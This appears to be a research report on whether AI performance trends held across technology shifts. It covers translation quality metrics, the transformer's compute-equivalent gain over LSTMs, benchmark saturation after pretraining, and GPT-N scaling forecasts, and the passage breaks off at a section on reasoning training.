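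The company forecast that editing time would reach one second a word around 2028, when a machine translation would take no longer to check than a good human one. *The path to signularity is not linear*, by Logrus Global, another translation company, objects that each reduction in errors is far harder than the last, so the curve should flatten. The two published endpoints fit either view. A steady fall of 7.7% a year, which flattens over time, also takes editing time from 3.5 seconds a word to 2 in seven years, but it wouldn't reach one second until about 2031. Translated does not seem to have published any values after 2022, so it is unknown whether editing time has kept falling as forecast.

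### Large language models and the end of BLEU

The next big change in translation was the arrival of LLMs, which learn mostly from ordinary text instead of pairs of translated sentences. The organisers of WMT gave their view of it in the titles of their annual reports, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites. In 2023 they wrote that LLMs were "not quite there yet", in 2024 that the LLM era had arrived but machine translation was "not solved yet", and in 2025 that it was "time to stop evaluating on easy test sets".

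By then, researchers had largely turned against BLEU. The contest's 2022 report on evaluation methods has "Stop using BLEU" in its title and recommends neural measures as better and more robust (cited in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, 2026). *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) explains that researchers build these measures by training language models further on human ratings. They can credit a good translation that uses different words from the reference. This matters more as systems improve, because a growing share of the differences from the reference are legitimate choices rather than mistakes.

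The new measures also have biases. Some translation systems generate many versions of a sentence and use an automatic measure to pick the best, which can inflate their scores on similar measures. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns of this problem and treats human evaluation as the official result.

It has become hard to compare the best systems with human translators. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an entry in that year's contest, describes an LLM judge that put general-purpose systems such as GPT 5.5 near the top. Machine translations that people had corrected did best, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The from-scratch translations may have been less polished, or the judge may have been biased toward wording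 close to the original sentence. According to the paper, only human judgments could settle which explanation is right.

In that year's human evaluation, annotators marked the exact words that were wrong and graded each error as minor or major. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that they marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and graded 49.1% of them as major. The total includes weak systems as well as the best ones, so it is weak evidence of how close the best systems are to perfect translation. Human evaluation is also an inconsistent standard. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* found low agreement among human annotators, and on some tasks LLMs agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

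A forecaster can't extend the English–German BLEU trend to 2026 and check whether it continued after the switch to LLMs. The tests have become harder and the scoring has changed, so later results aren't on the same scale. Translated's editing times could provide a continuous series if the company published the values since 2022.

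## How much did replacing recurrent networks with transformers contribute?

Estimates of how much the transformer reduced training compute range from about 7-fold to about 350-fold. The low estimate comes from a statistical analysis of published results. The high one comes from experiments on very small models, extrapolated to the amounts of training compute used in 2023. Most of the gap depends on whether the transformer's advantage grows as models get larger.

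### How each network handles text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. A recurrent network does this with a memory h, a list of numbers of fixed length. At each step t, it combines the memory with the new token x:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The network predicts the next token from hₜ alone, so information from earlier in the text has to survive every update in between. The LSTM (long short-term memory) network uses learned gates to control how much of its memory to erase and how much new information to write. These gates help it remember for longer, but the memory still has a fixed size.

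A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token. It relates them through attention, as the translation systems did, but within a single text and without a recurrent network underneath. In each layer, it calculates a query q, a key k and a value v from each list. To update the token at position i, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to i and uses the results to weight an average of the values:

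αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d), oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

Here d is the length of each query and key. Token 500 can draw on token 1 directly, instead of through 499 updates, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A transformer can also train on all the tokens of a text at once, which suits graphics processors.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web pages, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs predicted early tokens in a stretch as well as transformers with the same number of parameters (adjustable numbers), but they did worse on later tokens. We would expect this result if the LSTMs' fixed-size memory were the problem.

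### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually score a language model by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 3 has a perplexity of about 20, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match its benefit. Suppose an LSTM needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 3, and a transformer needs 2 × 10¹⁹. The transformer's gain is 5, because the LSTM needs five times as much compute for the same result.

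Researchers generally assume that the gains from separate innovations multiply, so they use logarithms to divide the credit. An innovation that gives a tenfold gain gets a third of the credit for a 1,000-fold total gain, because 1,000 is 10³.

A small cut in loss can be equivalent to a large increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of their transformers was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11%.

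### An estimate from published results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected the scores of over 200 language models on Penn Treebank and two sets of Wikipedia articles. They fitted a formula in which the loss depends on the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the year Y:

L = (A/N^α) · e^(−r(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−s(Y − Y₀))

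The first term is the error from the model's limited size, and the second is the error from limited data. Each shrinks at a steady rate as methods improve. From this fit, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their main estimate of the total gain from better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 is about 22,000-fold.

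The formula isolated the transformer's contribution by allowing the predicted loss to be lower, by a constant proportion, for models that used the architecture. The data for this step included 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent. Transformers had a 4.6% lower loss, which corresponds to a median compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 times, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. On a log scale, that is about a fifth of all the algorithmic gains over nine years, or nearly two years of progress.

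The interval is wide partly because few usable results predate 2017, and because researchers tended to introduce new methods and larger models at the same time. Converting loss to compute adds uncertainty. A 4.6% cut in loss is equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.2 on the curves that Ho and colleagues fitted, but by only about 2.6 at the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured.

Ho and colleagues also cite a comparison in which a transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. That figure probably overstates the transformer's benefit, because recurrent translation systems also improved between 2014 and 2017.

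### An estimate from retraining

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the factor of 22,000 experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

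The components also contributed less together than their separate gains suggested. Four refinements made since 2017 were predicted to give a combined gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9, compared with a predicted 21.7. At this scale, the measured gains were far below 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained each kind of network at a range of sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss, as an estimate of how unpredictable the text would be even to a perfect model. They fitted the rest to a power law, A · C^(−a), where C is compute. A larger exponent a means the loss falls faster as compute grows.

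| Network | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with early components | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The modern components barely changed the exponent, but switching from the LSTM to the transformer did change it. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017 and 352 at a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

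The factor of 352 is for a transformer trained as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, with most extra compute spent on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that training data should grow as fast as model size. Correcting this mistake multiplied the gain by 3.7, and the other innovations Gundlach and colleagues counted multiplied it by another 2.6. The total gain is a factor of about 3,360, and the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of it on a log scale.

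| | Ho and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Published scores | New training runs, extrapolated |
| Total algorithmic gain | 22,000 | 3,360 |
| Gain from the transformer | 7.2 | 352 |
| Transformer's share of log gains | 20% | 72% |

The shares differ partly because the totals differ. A factor of 352 would be 59% of Ho and colleagues' larger total. Gundlach and colleagues also write that Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with a gain of 60. That would bring the two papers' estimates closer, but the figure appears to be the translation result of 61, not Ho and colleagues' own estimate.

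### Why the estimates differ

The disagreement is about the exponents. Suppose the loss is A · C^(−a) for the old method and B · C^(−b) for the new one. When the new method uses compute C, the old method needs some larger amount C₀ to reach the same loss:

A · C₀^(−a) = B · C^(−b)

Solving for C₀ gives (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a), and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

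If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute.

The exponents for the LSTM and the early transformer give a power of 0.089/0.067 − 1, or 0.33. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or about 4,750-fold from 2017 to 2023. That factor raised to the power of 0.33 is 16, so a gain of 77 in 2017 would have become about 1,200 by 2023 without any improvement to the transformer. This is close to the 1,309 they give for the transformer and the corrected balance of data together.

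Ho and colleagues' formula lowers the transformer's loss by the same proportion at every scale, which amounts to assuming equal exponents for both architectures. Their estimate of the gain therefore hardly depends on compute, at 6.6 for 10²² FLOP and 7.2 for 10²⁵. If the real advantage grew with compute, most of that growth would have appeared in the fit as yearly improvement in algorithms. They also tried formulas with different kinds of exponent, including some that changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well, so the data can't settle whether the advantage grew.

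The experiments support a growing advantage for transformers, but the extrapolation goes far beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, this took around 10¹⁷ FLOP. The power laws use results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, so the LSTM fit covers roughly a tenfold range of compute. The 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger than the biggest LSTM run. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need nearly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a transformer with that budget, which is tens of millions of times more than any run in these experiments used.

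Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the result of such a long extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and acknowledge that better settings might have improved its scaling exponent. They used a single layer because two layers did worse in their tests, and they backpropagated through only 32 tokens at a time. But their texts were only 128 tokens long, so the transformer had little opportunity to use its main strength, handling long contexts.

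Ho and colleagues' interval of 3.3 to 45.7 includes the gains of 7.9 and 29 from small models, but not the estimates of 77 and 352. So a gain of about ten to thirty at small scales is reasonably well supported, while a gain in the hundreds depends on the lines staying straight.

### Do the slopes really differ?

Recurrent networks already improved predictably with scale. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained them on samples containing 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word text dataset and found the best model size for each sample. The loss followed a smooth power law in the amount of data. The exponent was almost exactly the same for LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, a rather different recurrent design. LSTMs with four layers were about 1.5% less accurate than those with two, but their loss fell at the same rate.

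Hestness and colleagues concluded from such results that a better design shifts the line down without making it steeper. If this also held for the transformer, its gain would be constant, as Ho and colleagues assumed. But the language models that Hestness and colleagues compared were all recurrent.

| Network | What increased | Exponent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, predicting words | Data | 0.066 | Hestness and colleagues |
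| Recurrent, predicting characters | Data | 0.094–0.095 | Hestness and colleagues |
| Transformer | Data | 0.095 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Transformer | Parameters | 0.076 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Transformer | Compute | 0.050 | Kaplan and colleagues |

Only the exponents for data in the table can be compared directly. Ten times as much data cut the loss by 14% for the recurrent networks that predicted words and by 20% for the transformers. The transformers' steeper slope may not be due to their architecture, because recurrent networks that predicted characters had the same exponent as the transformers. The choice of what to predict can evidently change the slope as much as the architecture supposedly does.

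The exponents for compute are even more misleading to compare across papers. Kaplan and colleagues' transformers have an exponent of 0.050, lower than the 0.067 Gundlach and colleagues found for LSTMs. But only Gundlach and colleagues subtracted a minimum loss before fitting, which makes the slope steeper.

The best evidence comes from training both architectures on the same text, as Gundlach and colleagues did. They also cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which found that transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs on recorded speech. Transformers probably do scale more steeply, but nobody has measured the difference accurately enough to extrapolate it over five orders of magnitude.

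### Counting the same switch every year

If the transformer's advantage does grow with scale, estimates of how fast algorithms improve should be interpreted differently. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of how Ho and colleagues measured progress. He imagines that everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger in 2025 than in 2018, Ho and colleagues' method will show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even though the algorithms stayed the same.

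Byrnes guesses that other changes to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He bases his criticism on Gundlach and colleagues' results, so it doesn't independently support them, and he writes that he isn't an expert. But the double counting follows from the formula for the gain whenever the new exponent is larger than the old one.

Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example using a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs improves by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers of the same size, so the rate of improvement relative to those is zero. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who wants to know how quickly researchers are finding better methods should use the second.

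Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that the earlier estimates, which Epoch researchers helped produce, may not measure what those researchers thought. It suggests that much of the apparent progress may come from a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale, or from better data.

Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, cost about $43,000. Nanochat can train a model to the same score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, halving roughly every nine months. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering optimisations for 2.5 and better data for 8. These guesses illustrate how costs could fall quickly while algorithms improve slowly.

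Some experimental evidence supports the importance of data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared model designs and training data from 2019 onwards. On what the paper calls a naive interpretation, most of the progress up to 2024 came from better data. All of that progress came after the switch to transformers, so it doesn't reduce the transformer's own contribution.

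Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the growth of such gains with scale as weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from past progress. The formula also implies that if training compute stopped growing, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too, and the measured rate of algorithmic progress would fall even if researchers were as productive as before.

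### Is the switch visible in the perplexity record?

A jump in efficiency may not stand out in the record, because training compute was growing so quickly. The table converts each estimate of the gain into years of progress. The first column of years assumes that the earlier trend came only from compute, which grew 4.1-fold a year. The second adds Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, so that effective compute doubles every three and a half months.

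| Transformer's gain | Years ahead, compute only | Years ahead, compute and algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (Ho and colleagues) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 77 (Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 budgets) | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 352 (Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets) | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Every figure is within the five-year margin for counting a trend as having survived. The figures in the second column are probably slightly too low, because the estimate of earlier algorithmic progress includes some of the transformer's contribution.

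Ho and colleagues used the scores to compare the rate of algorithmic progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the 2017 cutoff and slightly faster after the others. The transformer paper came out in 2017, but the earliest transformer of the modern language-model type in their data dates from 2018, when the cutoff shows only a slight increase. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but that they could have missed a smaller one with their data.

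They also estimated how much of the fall in perplexity between particular models came from scale and how much from better methods.

| From | To | Larger models and more data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

Better methods contributed a smaller share of progress in the period that includes the switch to transformers than in the period before. But these figures come from the version of the formula that assumes steady yearly progress, which would spread a sudden gain over the surrounding years. They are therefore poor evidence against a sudden gain from transformers, though they are good evidence that scale mattered a lot.

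The trend in perplexity probably continued through the switch to transformers, but that conclusion depends on fitted rates of progress. The raw yearly records can't be compared reliably, because researchers split text into tokens differently and used different test procedures, both of which affect perplexity. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about the exponents, the trend also became somewhat steeper. Ten times as much compute removed 14% of the avoidable loss for LSTMs and 19% for early transformers, a difference that would have been easy to miss in the first few years.

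## What did self-supervised pretraining do to language benchmarks?

From late 2018, pretrained models set records on most major language benchmarks. How far these records were ahead of the earlier trend varied by benchmark. On SQuAD, a question-answering test then two years old, the record was never more than about a year ahead. On a 2003 test of finding names in text, it was 8 to 13 years ahead by 2020. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests, came out too late to have a trend from before pretraining.

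### From labelled examples to raw text

A network trained from scratch starts each task with random weights. To find names in news stories, for example, it has to learn from about a thousand labelled articles both what words mean and which ones are names.

Researchers gave networks word vectors already learned from raw text, such as word2vec and GloVe. The rest of the network was still trained from scratch, and each word had only one vector, so "bank" had the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about money.

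Researchers had also trained on large amounts of raw text before 2018. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, point out that by 2007 Google had built a language model from two trillion tokens. That model counted short runs of words and was one component of a translation system. In 2018, researchers began to pretrain whole networks and reuse them for many tasks.

ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, used recurrent networks that learned to predict the next word and the previous word. Their internal states gave each word a vector that depended on the rest of the sentence. Researchers fed these vectors into the networks they had already designed for each task.

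OpenAI's GPT, released in June 2018, was a transformer that learned to predict each token from the ones before it. Researchers then fine-tuned it, which means that they continued training all its weights on labelled examples of one task. BERT, released that October, learned to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. To answer a question about a passage, BERT reads both together and produces a list of numbers Tᵢ for each token. Fine-tuning adds only two new lists, S for the start of the answer and E for the end:

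p(answer starts at token i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

The same formula with E gives the end of the answer. Researchers no longer needed to design a special network for the task. The following year, Ying asked in a Stanford student project, *Really Paying Attention*, whether pretrained models would end the practice of designing a separate network for each task.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do many tasks through prompting, without fine-tuning. The prompt usually includes some solved examples, and the model's weights stay the same.

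### SQuAD before and after BERT

SQuAD 1.1, the original version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has over 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of the passage. The main score, F1, combines precision P, the share of the program's words that are in the correct answer, with recall R, the share of the correct answer's words that the program gives:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

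If the correct answer is "Robert Kennedy" and a program gives "Robert F. Kennedy", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 80%. A stricter score, exact match, gives no credit for this answer.

The records below come from the official leaderboard, which Stanford maintains. The error is 100 minus F1.

| End of year | Best F1 | Gain in points | Fall in error | Record holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 80.4% | – | – | Dynamic Coattention Networks |
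| 2017 | 88.2% | 7.8 | 40% | AttentionReader+ |
| 2018 | 93.2% | 5.0 | 42% | BERT |
| 2019 | 95.1% | 1.9 | 28% | XLNet |
| 2020 | 95.4% | 0.3 | 6% | LUKE |
| 2021 | 95.7% | 0.3 | 7% | ANNA |

The error fell by almost the same proportion in 2018 as in 2017. From November 2016 to October 2017, just before the first ELMo entry, it was falling at a rate of 32% a year. BERT was 0.8 years ahead of that trend in October 2018. XLNet, another pretrained transformer, was a year ahead in May 2019. By July 2021 the record was 0.8 years behind.

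BERT's lead over the trend depends on when the trend starts. F1 rose by almost ten points from August 2016, when the leaderboard's first entries appeared, to November. If the trend starts in August, BERT was only about two weeks ahead of it.

The record rose much less than the scores of individual systems. Adding ELMo raised an Allen Institute system's score by nearly five points, from 81.0% in September 2017 to 85.8% in November. The record was already 86.5% because other teams had designed better networks. Combining several copies of the ELMo system then raised the record by about one point, to 87.4%. A forecaster who watched only the record would have underestimated how much pretraining could add.

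The benchmark also left little room for a large break from the trend. To be five years ahead of the trend in October 2018, BERT would have needed an F1 of 98.6%, which is higher than people score. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues answered about a thousand of the questions themselves, after practising on 500 others, and did about as well as XLNet.

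Their result also makes it hard to say when programs overtook humans. The first estimate of human F1 on SQuAD was 86.8%, which an ELMo system passed in November 2017. The leaderboard's figure is 91.2%, which nlnet, a Microsoft system, passed on 26 September 2018, nine days before BERT's entry. Programs had already passed the human exact-match score in January 2018. Measured against Miller and colleagues' human score, programs did not match humans until 2019.

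The gains were real. Miller and colleagues wrote new questions about other Wikipedia articles and tested over 100 systems from the leaderboard. Scores on the new questions differed from the originals by an average of 1.5 points. If researchers had tuned their systems to the test, the newest ones would have lost more than the older ones, but they did not. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, which might have helped it, but the systems lost only 3.8 points on average when the passages came from the *New York Times*. They lost 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, where human scores fell by about three.

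### An older test of finding names

CoNLL-2003 is a test of named-entity recognition, in which a program finds the names in news stories and labels them as people, organisations, places or something else. It was 15 years old when BERT appeared, so it has a much longer earlier trend. These are the approximate records from published papers:

| Year | Best F1 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 88.8% | Hand-designed features |
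| 2009 | 90.8% | Hand-designed features, with word groups learned from raw text |
| 2016 | 91.6% | Recurrent network with word vectors |
| 2018 | 93.1% | Recurrent network with pretrained recurrent language models |
| 2020 | 94.3% | Pretrained transformer (LUKE) |

F1 rose by 0.22 points a year from 2003 to 2016 and by 0.67 points a year from 2016 to 2020. By 2020 the record was 8 years ahead of the old trend on the raw scale and 13 years on a log scale. Both exceed the five-year margin for saying that a trend survived. The transformer can't explain the whole break, because the 2018 record holder was a recurrent model that scored slightly above BERT's 92.8%.

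Pretraining broke the trend on CoNLL-2003 but not on SQuAD because earlier progress had been much slower on CoNLL-2003. BERT removed 18% of the remaining error on SQuAD, and the first two years of pretraining removed about the same share on CoNLL-2003. At the old rates, that was six months of progress on SQuAD and eight and a half years on CoNLL-2003. Researchers were still finding easy improvements on SQuAD, while progress on the older test had almost stopped. Such slow progress also makes small differences look large when they are converted to years. Retraining the same network can change its CoNLL-2003 score by 0.2 or 0.3 points, which is about a year of progress at the old rate.

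### Benchmarks that began during the switch

GLUE combines nine language-understanding tasks into one score, and SuperGLUE is a harder successor with eight. SQuAD 2.0 adds over 50,000 questions that the given passage doesn't answer, and programs have to recognise that they are unanswerable.

| Benchmark | Launch | First baseline | Human baseline | Date programs passed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
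| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 51% | 91.2% | September 2018 | 27 months |
| GLUE | April 2018 | About 70 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 14 months |
| SQuAD 2.0 | May 2018 | 66% | 89.5% | March 2019 | 10 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 20 months |

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) recalls that GLUE's creators had thought that solving the benchmark was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". BERT raised the best GLUE score from 72.8 to 80.5.

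GLUE had existed for only six months, and its first baselines already used ELMo, so what looks like a broken trend may not be one. SuperGLUE launched with BERT as a baseline, so its entire history came after the switch. Neither benchmark can show how fast scores would have risen without pretraining.

On SQuAD 2.0, a forecaster who treats a few months of data as the earlier trend would underestimate the effect of pretraining. Google's BERT entry scored 83.1% on 8 November 2018, five points above the best score without BERT. Before the first BERT entry, the record had risen quickly, from 66.3% on 30 May to 78.0% on 5 November, mainly because the benchmark was new and researchers were adapting systems from SQuAD 1.1. A straight line through those two scores reaches the human baseline in April 2019, or in August if error is plotted on a log scale. Programs passed the baseline on 20 March, so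 by the April estimate pretraining seems to have made almost no difference.

Creators also choose how hard a new benchmark will be, often by testing it on current models. An extreme case is Adversarial NLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool the best available models. Kiela and colleagues report that models with over 90% accuracy on older tests of the same skill could not exceed 50% on its later rounds. The gap comes partly from how people chose the questions, so a forecaster can't combine the scores into one trend.

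### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Kiela and colleagues put several popular benchmarks on a common scale, with the first score at −1 and human performance at 0:

(score − human) / (human − first score)

Kiela and colleagues concluded that programs once took decades to reach human scores but now take only a few years on newer benchmarks. This may not mean that progress has sped up. Many benchmarks from 2018 onwards began with a strong pretrained baseline about 20 points below the human score, and at the same speed a 20-point gap takes less time to close than a 40-point gap. Kiela and colleagues also proposed Dynabench, a platform where people keep writing new questions to fool the latest models. That would delay saturation, but a test that keeps changing can't provide a long trend. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) also found that most Dynabench tasks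 had no human score.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) studied a much larger sample of 3,765 language and vision benchmarks from the website Papers With Code. Only about half had results from three or more dates. The researchers took the 1,079 score histories with at least five records over at least a year and used a neural network to group them by shape. About 43% grew steadily, 35% rose early and then levelled off, and 22% stayed flat for a while and then rose suddenly.

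They also measured each new record as a share of the benchmark's total gain:

(new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

In language, these steps were modest until 2018, and large ones clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues suggest that language abilities improved sharply while benchmarks still had room to show it. That fits CoNLL-2003, but the measure is flawed because researchers created many new benchmarks between 2015 and 2019, and new benchmarks tend to have large early steps whatever the method. On SQuAD 1.1, BERT's step was 6% of the total gain, while a step in October 2016, two months after the first entries, was 24%. Ott and colleagues also estimate that the website covered only about a third of record results, and missing records make the remaining steps look larger.

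Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition of saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models score too closely to tell apart and those scores are near the highest level anyone has observed. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated, and a new kind of model may raise scores again. Scores that level off before a change of method can therefore mean that either the benchmark or the old method has reached its limit.

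Their index compares the best score s₁ with the fifth best s₅, on a test with n questions:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

An index near 1 means the difference is small compared with the expected noise. By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping the test questions private did little to prevent saturation, but having experts choose them seemed to help.

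The exact values depend heavily on whether the calculation divides by the number of test questions or by its square root. Statisticians would normally use the number itself, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root so that very large tests don't dominate. SQuAD 1.1 has 9,533 test questions, and its five best scores run from 95.7% down to 94.9%. Its index is 0.93 with the square root and 0.001 with the full number, so the same leaderboard looks either almost completely saturated or not saturated at all. Akhtar and colleagues found that the ranking of benchmarks stays similar under both choices, but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same category out of five. The count of 29 is therefore less reliable than the finding that older benchmarks are more saturated.

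### A forecast made after the switch

GPT-3 would have been easy to miss in a chart of benchmark records. With examples in its prompt, it scored about 70% on SQuAD 2.0, roughly the record as of June 2018, while the best fine-tuned system in 2020 scored 93%. GPT-3 was important because it could do many tasks without fine-tuning and because performance improved steadily with scale.

Lukas Finnveden extrapolated that improvement later in 2020, in a post called *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes on dozens of benchmarks. Finnveden sorted the results into 11 categories and put each on a scale from random guessing to his estimate of the maximum:

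(accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance)

He fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves to these scores, plotted against the logarithm of each model's loss. He then used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much compute it would take to lower the loss further.

GPT-3's scores fit the trend set by smaller models. Finnveden estimated that near-maximum scores would need at least 1,000 times more compute than GPT-3 used. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times more were enough, and thought that 100,000 to a million times more would more likely than not be enough. Better algorithms might reduce these figures about tenfold.

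Most categories improved at similar rates. The exceptions were Adversarial NLI, arithmetic and unscrambling words. On Adversarial NLI, only the largest model did better than chance. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words showed no progress among small models, then improved very quickly as models grew larger. OpenAI's simple average accelerated at the end because it included ten arithmetic tests. Finnveden's average, which gave each category equal weight, was much smoother.

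He checked the forecast in April 2022, in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, used about eight times GPT-3's compute. Its average score was right on trend. It scored above the curve for SuperGLUE, on the curves for common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, and below the curves for three other categories. In 2023 he added GPT-4, which by an outside estimate used roughly 60 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI had published scores for only four of the benchmarks. One score was above its curve, one was on it and two were below, and the average was again on trend.

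The forecast did well for one of its kind, though the models' results were perhaps slightly disappointing. PaLM and GPT-4 had better algorithms than GPT-3, so they should have been above a trend based on scale alone, as Finnveden himself noted about PaLM. He also warned that the category weights were arbitrary, so the exact match in the average may be partly luck. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found much the same pattern in a back-test, with combined scores moderately predictable from compute and single tasks less so.

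The series of updates stops at GPT-4, so this method hasn't tested the most important part of the forecast, the compute needed for near-maximum scores. Contamination would complicate any later test because, as Saphra and colleagues note, models have seen some benchmark questions during training, which inflates their scores by an unknown amount. Every model in the comparison was a pretrained transformer, so the forecast's success is evidence that a trend can last while its driver stays the same, but it doesn't show whether a trend would continue if the driver changed.

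### Old and new benchmarks

SQuAD 1.1 existed before the switch to self-supervised pretraining, and its trend survived by the five-year standard. This is weak evidence that trends survive in general, because the benchmark was new and scores were too close to the ceiling to show a large break. CoNLL-2003 is better evidence because it has a long history, and its trend became three to four times steeper, depending on the scale. Ott and colleagues found a slight cluster of large gains in 2018 and 2019, which also suggests faster progress.

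Scores on GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0 show that pretrained models improved very quickly, but these benchmarks have too little history from before the switch to pretraining to show how much of that speed was new.

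## Did trends hold when reasoning training arrived in 2024?

When reasoning training arrived, the record score on the broadest measure of AI ability jumped by less than a year's progress at the earlier rate, then rose about twice as fast as before. By June 2026 it was two to three years ahead of the most plausible versions of the earlier trend. That is within the five-year margin for counting a trend as having survived, but the lead was still growing.

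Researchers can measure the switch to reasoning training better than any earlier switch, because both main measures cover many tasks and include models from well before and well after o1's release in September 2024.

### What o1 changed

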